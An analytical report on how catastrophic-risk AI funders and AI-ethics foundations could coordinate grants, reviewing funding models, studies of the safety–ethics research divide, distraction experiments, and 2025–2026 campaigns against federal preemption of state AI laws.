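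A matching pledge works without much trust. If the second donor adds a dollar to shared work for each dollar from the first, the first donor's dollar produces 1.4 of value by that donor's standards, compared with 1 if the donor gives it to its own cause. With these numbers, any match above 43 cents on the dollar makes shared work the better choice for the first donor. Tallinn's dollar-for-dollar pledge to Tarbell would have met that threshold, but the 25 cents offered for gifts to the Centre for the Governance of AI would not. Using the standard economic model, Faias and colleagues report that small matching grants leave everyone better off when everyone already contributes, and that two givers who subsidize each other at the right rates can reach an efficient outcome. All this assumes that the matching money would not otherwise have gone to the same grantee.

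The donors could also use a formula to divide their money. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, note that Open Philanthropy asked academics in 2017 for ways to coordinate giving by different foundations. They propose the Nash product rule, which multiplies the donors' benefits together, giving more weight to donors who contribute more, and picks the division with the largest result. They prove that under this rule nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, and that each donor's money goes only to projects that donor finds acceptable. In the example above, the rule would put all 20 units into shared work.

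Donors can gain under this rule by lying about what they value. If one of them claims to value shared work at only 0.4 a unit, the rule gives about 3.3 units to that donor's own cause and the remaining 16.7 to shared work. The lying donor's real benefit rises from 14 to 15, and the honest donor's falls to 11.7. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a proof that every efficient rule of this kind has it unless a single donor dictates the result. A foundation negotiating over a shared fund would have the same reason to understate its interest in journalism.

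### Dividing the work

So far the donors have competed over who pays for the same thing, but they may also need each other's different strengths. Suppose that good AI policy requires both technical work and public organizing, and that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer. For example, a working test for dangerous models and a campaign for a law requiring it would each achieve little without the other.

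Each donor again has 10 units of money. The catastrophic-risk donor gets 2 units of technical work or 1 unit of organizing for each unit it spends, and the public-interest donor gets 1 unit of technical work or 2 of organizing. A donor working alone gets 6.7 units of each kind of work by spending a third of its money on what it does well and the rest on what it does less well, so the two donors together get 13.3 of each. If each donor funds only what it does well, they get 20 of each, which is 50% more for the same money.

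This works only if both donors do their part. If the public-interest donor halves its spending on organizing without telling the other, progress falls from 20 to 10 and half the technical work is wasted. If it stops spending on organizing, progress falls to zero until the other donor notices and adjusts.

Unequal budgets cause more trouble. Give the catastrophic-risk donor 30 units and the public-interest donor 10, a smaller gap than the one between Coefficient and Humanity AI:

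| Arrangement | Progress |
|---|---|
| Each donor funds only what it does best | 20 |
| Each donor funds both kinds of work separately | 26.7 |
| The richer donor also pays for some organizing | 33.3 |
| The richer donor gives 10 units to the other to spend on organizing | 40 |

A strict division of labor is the worst of the four, because the richer donor buys three times as much technical work as anyone can use. The best choice is for that donor to give a third of its budget to the other, which knows organizing better. Coefficient Giving (2025) described a precedent outside AI. Its 2022 Regranting Challenge gave $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, to spend in areas where they had more expertise. A similar grant to Humanity AI would make sense if Coefficient valued organizing and thought the foundations were better at it.

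Whether technical work and organizing depend on each other this closely is an empirical question. If each were useful without the other, every donor could do what it does best without needing an agreement.

Dividing the work well may not require a joint fund. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who want every charity they support to do reasonably well, and so care most about the one with the least money. In the paper's first example, one donor has $900 for charities A, B and C, and another has $100 for C and D. If each donor splits its money evenly, C gets $350 and D only $50. The second donor would do better to give the full $100 to D, since A, B and C would still get $300 each from the first donor.

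Brandt and colleagues prove that donors with such preferences have exactly one stable division of their money, and that this division is efficient. Neither individuals nor groups can gain by lying about their preferences, as they can under the Nash product rule. Donors can also gradually approach the stable division without a central office if they give regularly and adjust each round after seeing what charities have received.

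The main condition is that charities disclose the donations they receive, but both groups of AI funders leave some of their grants unpublished. Publishing grants promptly would be an easy way to improve the division of labor, even between funders who never want to be publicly associated.

### When it matters whose dollar it is

These models treat money as fully fungible. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is much less fungible in policy work than in, say, delivering direct services. Policymakers look at who funds an advocacy group, so the source of its money affects its influence. A conservative group benefits from recognizably conservative funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. The same argument would apply to a civil rights group, whose allies might find Ford's money reassuring but have questions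 about Coefficient's.

For this reason, Coefficient said that its work with other AI donors usually meant advising them on their own giving instead of setting up central pooled funds. Six weeks later, in November 2025, it turned its program areas into funds that any large donor could join, but it kept custom lists of suggested grants for areas where a variety of funders is especially important. Pooling is easiest in cases like its Lead Exposure Action Fund, which brought together 12 partners and more than $125 million. Unlike in AI policy, the partners agreed on the goal, researchers can measure lead in people's blood, and few people care whose name is on the grant.

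Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Such a limit, or donor-share cap, changes what an outside gift is worth. If no more than a share *s* of a grantee's budget may come from Coefficient, each outside dollar makes room for *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars of Coefficient's money:

| Cap on the main donor's share | Money unlocked by each outside dollar |
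|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 |
| 40% | $0.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 75% | $3.00 |

Coefficient describes the effect as an implicit match of about one to one. The match also works in reverse, so with a 50% cap, a foundation that withdraws $1 million may cost the grantee $2 million.

A foundation considering a shared grantee should therefore ask how the other donor will respond. If that donor will top up the grantee's budget to a set target, the foundation's dollar adds nothing to the budget and frees a dollar for the other donor's priorities. If the other donor has already fixed its gift, the foundation's dollar raises the budget by a dollar. If the other donor is held back only by a rule against providing more than 50% of the budget, the foundation's dollar raises the budget by two dollars, because it allows the other donor to give one more. GiveWell's solution in 2014 was for Good Ventures, the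 foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to announce its grants before other donors decided. The large donor moved first, as in Varian's model, but it committed a substantial amount, so smaller donors could count on their gifts making a difference.

The implicit match is also worth less than it looks because Coefficient would otherwise have granted the unlocked money elsewhere. If its next-best grant were 80% as good, each unlocked dollar would add only 20 cents of value. As with Tallinn's matching pledges, the outside dollar can come from any other donor, so caps give grantees no particular reason to approach ethics funders.

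Caps are also impractical for some grantees. Under a 50% cap, Resolution, which relies entirely on Coefficient, would have to raise another $160 million elsewhere to keep its full grant. Caps seem much more practical for policy groups, which have smaller budgets and more to lose from seeming to depend on one donor.

Coefficient thinks the grants it recommends to new donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It gives no calculation for this estimate and was trying to recruit donors, so the figure deserves some caution. Its reasons for the estimate are more persuasive. Some promising grants fall outside what Good Ventures will fund, and a field with one dominant donor inherits that donor's blind spots. Coefficient admits it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and is glad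 a smaller fund was already active there.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, had made a similar case a year earlier in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wrote that people can't infer his team's reasons from a rejection, because the team often declines work it considers good when another funder would suit it better. He thought some organizations do more good with little or no money from Good Ventures, including policy groups outside the United States and groups that want no link to a funder with past or present ties to AI companies. His team was also advising more than 20 other donors. They turned down most of its suggestions, but he thought that between them they often ended up funding the intended grantees.

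Muehlhauser says that his team spends almost no time advocating particular policies and that its grantees sometimes argue for nearly opposite ones. Most of the money had gone to training people and to basic research. A public-interest foundation might find it easier to share a grantee with such a funder than with one that runs its own campaigns, though the funding's purpose was still to reduce catastrophic risks. Other commenters doubted that independent donors were filling the gaps Good Ventures left. If even donors who take the same advice may not fill each other's gaps, foundations with different aims shouldn't assume that someone else will fill theirs.

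Keeping grants separate can also make sense when the donor's identity matters. Suppose a group has a budget of 100 and a new donor offers 10. If critics' reaction to the donor makes all the group's work 5% less effective, the group still gains, because its new budget of 110 achieves as much as 104.5 would have without the reaction. If the loss is more than about 9%, which is the gift's share of the new budget, the group should refuse. Token grants are therefore the riskiest kind, because they can tie the group to the donor as fully as a large grant would while adding very little money. A later section covers how large such losses have been in practice.

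### Work that one side considers harmful

Brandl et al. and Brandt et al. both assume that donors may see a project as worthless but never as harmful. But some AI donors would pay to prevent projects that others want to fund.

The clearest example is open-weight models, which Humanity AI's open call favors. Coefficient Giving has supported think tanks that study how to keep the weights of advanced models from being stolen, and how to build enforcement mechanisms into chips. Releasing weights openly is compatible with preventing their theft when the model is a small one that helps tenants read their leases, but not when the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because anyone could download the published weights without having to steal them.

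The number of companies that build the most advanced AI is another source of conflict. Some people who work on catastrophic risk have preferred only a few, because fewer competitors might be less likely to race and easier to supervise. A foundation that works on corporate power sees that concentration as the problem it exists to solve. Controls on advanced chips could slow a dangerous race but also keep poorer countries dependent on richer ones. Measures strict enough to stop every dangerous project might involve surveillance that civil liberties groups would oppose.

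Even modest disagreement of this kind can make a pooled fund worse for a donor than giving alone. If the two donors in the earlier example pool their 10 units each, one of them does better alone once more than about 12% of the pool goes to projects it considers as harmful as its own work is good. Donors can avoid this problem by giving each donor a veto, by limiting the pool to subjects such as whistleblower protection, or by using aligned grantmaking.

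But a donor that stays out of the pool can't stop the other from funding those projects with its own money. If each unit the other side spends on its own cause does 0.5 of harm by a donor's standards, each donor gets 5 when they work apart and 14 when both pay for shared work. In principle, then, opponents have more to gain from a deal than donors who are indifferent to each other's causes. For example, Ford and Coefficient could agree to pay for better evidence on which open models are dangerous before either pays for another campaign about them. Such deals are hard to enforce, and a foundation might have trouble explaining to its grantees why it agreed.

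The conflict is only partial, because some catastrophic-risk donors share the foundations' concern about powerful companies, even where they would choose different remedies. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, objects to letting "a handful of corporations" decide the future and wants AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Muehlhauser wrote that his team was unsure whether losing control of AI or the concentration of power was the greater worry.

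### The cost of delay and of shared mistakes

Agreement takes time, and the two groups probably disagree about how much the delay matters. Coefficient Giving thinks money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organizations need time to hire and grow. If money loses a fifth of its value with each year of waiting, the donors in the co-funding example could negotiate for about 18 months before they would have done better by giving separately. If it loses half, they have less than six months. Humanity AI took about seven months to make its first pooled grants, and its members had far more in common than these two groups do.

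However, pooling doesn't have to be slow. EA Funds, which manages pooled money for donors in the effective altruism movement, is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team meant to give applicants quick answers. It argues that a pooled fund's staff hear about more small projects than a single donor would and learn from seeing many applications, and that pooling spreads the cost of checking and paying grantees. Donors can save time by leaving decisions to the staff, but Ford and Coefficient would be much less likely to do that, at least at first. Quick joint grants seem more realistic if the funders agree on the rules once, then let a few people choose projects within them.

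A joint decision also gives a good project only one chance. Suppose each of two funders wrongly rejects 40% of good proposals. If they judge independently, both will reject only 16% of good proposals. But bad proposals also get two chances. If each funder accepts 20% of them, 36% will get money from at least one funder. For a newsroom or a training course, the extra chance is probably worth some waste. For a project that could do serious damage, such as releasing a dangerous model, two independent funders are riskier than one careful joint committee.

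Having several donors doesn't guarantee independent judgment. If 20 donors all take Coefficient's advice, they may repeat its mistakes. MacArthur and Coefficient have different staff, contacts and ideas about what can go wrong, so their judgments are more likely to be independent. They would lose some of that independence if they discussed every proposal until they agreed.

Donors whose money comes from AI companies can also run short of money at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the expected next wave of safety funding depends on these companies going public. One of the people Chen consulted cited an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance that the leading companies lose most of their value within two years, and would have guessed higher. If the 10% estimate is right, a grantee with two donors whose wealth depends entirely on AI has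 about a 10% chance of losing both. If the second donor had a 10% chance of leaving for unrelated reasons, the risk of losing both would be 1%.

The real benefit of adding Ford or MacArthur would be smaller, since a crash would hurt them too. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding might matter much less after a crash, because AI progress would probably have slowed. That may be true of some alignment research, but a group helping workers whose employers already use AI would still have plenty of work.

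## Studies of whether the two causes are separate and whether they compete

Ford and Coefficient Giving could find shared grantees more easily if many researchers already worked on both groups' concerns. They would have more reason to stay apart if every gain for one cause took public attention, lawmakers' time or money away from the other. Studies now cover both points, but most count co-authors or survey the public, and almost none look at funders.

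### How separate the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within AI safety or within AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology in general, and the other three specialize in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They selected papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each paper was mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

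Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper. Papers that matched only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", were labeled pure safety, and those that matched only ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", pure ethics. About 9.5% of papers matched both lists and were labeled mixed. Some of these may mix only the vocabulary of the two fields, because "interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. They labeled each author based on all of that author's papers, then dropped everyone with a single paper and linked the remaining 4,564 authors to their co-authors.

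Of those authors, 51% were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with the headline figure. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay inside their own field. These two percentages match the headline figure exactly if every link counted is within safety, within ethics, or between the two. So the calculation probably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to the nearer field.

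The divide is still large. A rough calculation from the same percentages suggests that random pairing would put about 51% of these links within a single field, well below the actual 83%. But a funder can learn little from the 83% figure about the mixed authors, who are the most likely shared grantees.

The study is also known for its claim that very few people connect the two fields. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 1%, about 46 people, lie on 58%. However, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths and the top 1% on 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from a general feature of co-authorship, that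 a few prolific people are linked to everyone else.

bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, writes that removing the top 1% of these authors cuts the connection between the fields to zero. This is a misreading. The zero is the share of paths that run through the top 1%, and it also appears in the randomized networks. With 100 authors gone, the top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths.

Ethics researchers are also not a very close-knit group. Only 15% of ethics–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps through the network, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. The figure for safety–ethics pairs was 16.9%, so an ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from a safety researcher than from another ethics researcher. If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs could have reached each other.

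Roytburg and Miller recommend three remedies. The first is shared tests, such as a benchmark that requires a model both to resist attempts to get around its rules and to treat social groups fairly. The second is conference tracks and doctoral events where technical and social scientists must write together and face mixed review panels. The third is for the fields to borrow each other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for studying a model's inner workings could help audit models for bias, and ethics researchers' ways of consulting the public could help decide which values an AI system should follow.

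*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of papers, because co-authorship can't show whether the two fields read or attack each other. Both authors were fairness evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which need not be deliberate, since a paper could get that label just by sticking to its own subject. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

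Open hostility was rare in both fields. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's entire view of the problem, while 59 tried to join the two. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be hostile (1.48% against 0.34%), which fits Häggström's impression of the 2023 quarrel. The scores are uncertain, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own ratings at first matched the model's only modestly, and they changed some of theirs after reading its explanations. They also found many subjects common to both fields, including unexplained decisions, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of teaching AI systems human values.

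Surveys of researchers support the same conclusion. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area, though technical researchers worked across disciplines less than the others did. Participants from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious four scenarios were, and rated biased decisions and human extinction as the higher risks. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so their participants are probably friendlier to each other's field than average.

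*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Both groups of funders could find their concerns near the top. The percentages don't show whether the same experts chose both kinds of risk, so the list could combine the answers of two separate camps.

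### Why co-authorship is weak evidence about funders

bradleclerc argues that the research divide "maps almost perfectly onto a funding divide", and that the funding created it. Roytburg and Miller also list separate funding among the causes. But their data include no funders, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that studying such divides would take fieldwork.

Researchers mostly co-author papers with people who work nearby and use similar methods. A lawyer who studies hiring software and an engineer who studies reward hacking would seldom write a paper together, even if the same foundation funded both. MacArthur could therefore fund a safety laboratory and an ethics center without changing the co-authorship network. Researchers whose funders are hostile to each other can also write together without either funder noticing.

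Much of the work these donors fund, including journalism and lobbying, doesn't produce conference papers. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals and preprints, and safety researchers publish a lot of their work as preprints. Governments, universities and companies pay for much of the academic research that remains.

Many papers thank their funders in the acknowledgments, so someone could fairly easily add those names to the data on the 6,442 papers and check whether authors with the same funder work across the two fields more often. The data would then include funders, but it still would not show what effect they had.

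bradleclerc does describe one plausible way that funding could keep the fields apart. A researcher wants to use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to learn how language models encode racial bias. The catastrophic-risk funders find the proposal too concerned with justice, and the foundations find it too technical to judge. Nobody objects to it, and nobody pays. There are a few exceptions, such as the Cornell lab that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness evaluators chose. How often such proposals fail is unknown, because neither group publishes the applications it rejects.

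### What "distraction" can mean

Critics of the catastrophic-risk funders often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They could mean that the public worries less about bias or lost jobs, that legislators and regulators spend their time on catastrophes instead, or that donors move money from ethics work to safety work.

One of these claims can be true while the other is false. People can worry about two dangers as easily as one, but a legislative committee can hold a limited number of hearings and a donor can spend a dollar only once. So even very good evidence that the public can care about both dangers would not show that the budgets for both can grow together.

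*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a critic would have to show that the supposed effects occurred, that talk of extinction caused them, and that they drew effort away from present harms. Critics often cite the boom in AI investment as one such effect. The paper offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT set off both the investment and the fear of extinction.

### Public attention

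Only the claim about the public has had a proper experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each participant saw either five news headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group saw warnings that AI could destroy humanity, another saw coverage of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw praise for AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how big their impact would be.

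The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of getting a result at least that large by chance, corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
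| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

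Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that they found no consistent distraction, although a small effect on perceived impact remains possible.

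The experiments have other limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from following a year of news coverage. The ratings also allowed participants to be more worried about everything. Hoes and Gilardi asked for some rankings, but based their conclusion on the ratings. A harder test would make people divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk. The extinction headlines also described a danger without telling readers to ignore other problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* grants that a message could distract somewhat if it explicitly played down current harms. Some of the rhetoric in 2023 did explicitly play them down.

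Some readers have taken the experiments to prove much more than they do. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as showing that the whole distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts the result only for individuals and leaves open the questions about funding and regulators' attention. No direct replication of the experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026.

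A much smaller survey, which a student ran for a course on AI safety, asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. Those who answered about safety first were more supportive of policy against bias (a standardized effect of 0.23). Asking about bias first had no clear effect on support for safety policy. Neither order reduced concern, support for policy or support for research funding on the other subject, and people who worried about one tended to worry about the other (a correlation of 0.28). The survey is at best weak evidence, because three outcomes in two directions meant six tests, and six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

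Data from sources other than surveys are messier. In 2023 several well-known AI ethics advocates, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage than before it. A simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023, designed to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally, showed no clear effect for 10 of 14 ethics topics, people and organizations. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that works on biased AI, and with fewer for copyright and "AI ethics", although searches for the last two still rose a lot overall. The model could not account for other news that might have affected searches for several topics at once.

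Extinction messages may also be too weak to crowd out much concern about other AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. The extinction message did least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that public concern rises more in response to nearby harms such as lost jobs.

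### Lawmakers' and regulators' time

The evidence on whether talk of extinction drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms in 2023 is limited to a few examples, which suggest that it did not. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and election interference, among other subjects.

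The AI Safety Summit Britain hosted that November is a better example for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organizers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to address present harms. That may be true, but they would probably have said the same if present harms were losing their place on the agenda.

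Some more recent complaints are about the people who enforce the law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, writes that many officials in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's agenda has growing influence there. Grantees of the European AI & Society Fund are trying to influence the same office, so the two sides do compete for its staff's time. But Bertuzzi's article is a comment piece, not a measurement, and a safety unit might be expected to employ people who worry about catastrophes.

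*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examines the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Most require a company to act if its model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape control, but set no such trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Silva argues that AI safety's political and financial influence has shifted policy away from harms that already affect the public. The imbalance in the frameworks doesn't by itself prove such a shift, since the companies might otherwise have published nothing about discrimination either.

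Someone could test the claim by counting hearings, witnesses, staff hours and enforcement cases on each subject before and after 2023, ideally in several countries, but nobody seems to have done this. It is at least clear that lawmakers didn't stop working on present harms when extinction risk entered the debate.

### Grant money

The claim that the two causes compete for money matters most to funders and has been tested the least. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources". Catastrophic-risk funders do have more money, but this doesn't show that they took it from AI ethics.

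In 2023, at least, some leading ethics groups were getting larger grants than before:

| Donor and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

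The yearly amount rose by at least 65% in each case. Both Ford grants came in August 2023, five months after the letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the foundation may have planned them before the argument started. In 2021, MacArthur also gave DAIR a two-year grant of $1 million, and no renewal had appeared by late 2023.

Later grants mostly continue the pattern. Humanity AI's 2025 pledge was larger than the foundations' joint pledge of 2023, and its pool has since funded both DAIR and AI Now. Ford's three-year grant to the Algorithmic Justice League should have ended around August 2026, and the group isn't among the recipients Humanity AI and MacArthur have announced. Knowing whether Ford renewed that grant would help show whether the pattern has continued.

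None of this shows that total funding for ethics work rose, since the foundations' earlier AI spending is unknown. It also can't show what they would have given if nobody had talked about extinction. Coefficient's AI grantmaking has grown much faster over the same years, so the ethics funders' share of the combined money has almost certainly fallen. But Coefficient's growth came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, and there is little sign that he would otherwise have paid for work on hiring discrimination or unions.

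Publication counts are also indirect evidence of where research money goes. Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed fairly steady at 5–7%, but it had fallen to 4.2% by 2025 at the general machine-learning and language conferences, which most AI researchers attend.

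Most of that would be hard to blame on catastrophic-risk donors. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, which AI companies have commercial reasons to support. Silva also defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, who count work on robustness and explainability.

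Bo and colleagues asked researchers how much a lack of funding had held back their studies involving people. If safety work were taking money from ethics, researchers who study AI's social effects might report a greater shortage than technical researchers. The two groups gave similar scores, 2.2 and 2.1 respectively on a scale from 0 to 4. One interviewee, however, complained that at the conference "the safety groups have money and presence". The survey question covered only studies involving people, and no one who answered had left the field.

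A safety grant takes money from ethics work only if the donor would otherwise have funded ethics work, so donors who might fund either are the most informative. Packard backed the AI Safety Fund and later joined Humanity AI. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the fairness evaluators' total more than quadrupled in 2026 while the whole round nearly doubled, though some of that money may have gone to safety groups. Neither case looks like a trade-off, but two donors are far too few to settle whether the causes compete for funding.

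Anthropic's employees will soon form a much larger group of such donors, and many of them haven't yet chosen what to fund. An adviser who works with them could randomly assign each donor to hear first about either catastrophic risks or present harms, much as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines, and record where each donor gives.

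## Campaigns that joined the two constituencies

Several times since 2024, groups backed by ethics funders and groups backed by catastrophic-risk funders have campaigned for the same result. These campaigns are better evidence than co-authorship of whether the two sides can cooperate, because they had deadlines, opponents and recorded outcomes.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Public-interest groups wanted the Senate to remove the clause to protect state laws on deepfakes, privacy and automated decisions. Safety groups wanted it removed because they were asking states to regulate the most capable models, which Congress had not done.

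The opponents were unusually varied and included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals (The Markup, 2025). StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators signed one letter and 40 state attorneys general signed another. AI safety advocates were a small part of the opposition. The campaign needed little coordination because each group could write its own letter for its own reasons, as long as it made the same request.

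There is no sign that the two groups of funders paid for the campaign together. Humanity AI intended to fund the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which fought the later attempts at preemption, but Humanity AI did not launch until three months after the Senate vote. The tax rules on lobbying would also have complicated a joint fund.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the alliance's strength. The head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Associated Press reporters Brown and O'Brien that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived." Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had briefly agreed to a five-year version, then turned against it and co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. After that deal collapsed, few senators had much reason to defend the moratorium.

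The winning arguments were mostly about present harms. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the amendment's other sponsor, Maria Cantwell, mentions robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The Republicans who broke with their party worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Safety groups still benefited, because the moratorium would probably have blocked the law on the most capable models that California passed less than three months later.

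Supporters of preemption soon tried again. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers most of the later attempts:

| Date | Attempt | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A preemption clause in the annual defense bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling yet |
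| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| June 2026 | A draft bill to freeze state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Commission has sought public comments |
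| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would limit state rules for developers of the largest models | A sponsor is rewriting it |

The alliance held together over the defense bill. In a November letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), civil rights and consumer protection groups urged congressional leaders to keep out the clause preempting state AI laws. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and state lawmakers with its removal. MacKenzie's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, took part in the campaign. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* also lists AI safety advocates, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter. It argues that the alliance lasted because Republican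 leaders kept offering a ban on state rules with no serious federal rules in return.

The June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies in return for a three-year freeze on state laws. Both constituencies objected, for different reasons. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the freeze. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Tougher audits might have won over the safety group but would have done little for a union that wanted states to regulate AI at work.

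The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, could divide the alliance along similar lines. It would apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, the rules safety groups have worked hardest to get. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI, so public-interest groups would keep more of what they want. But safety groups might accept the loss if the federal rules were strong enough.

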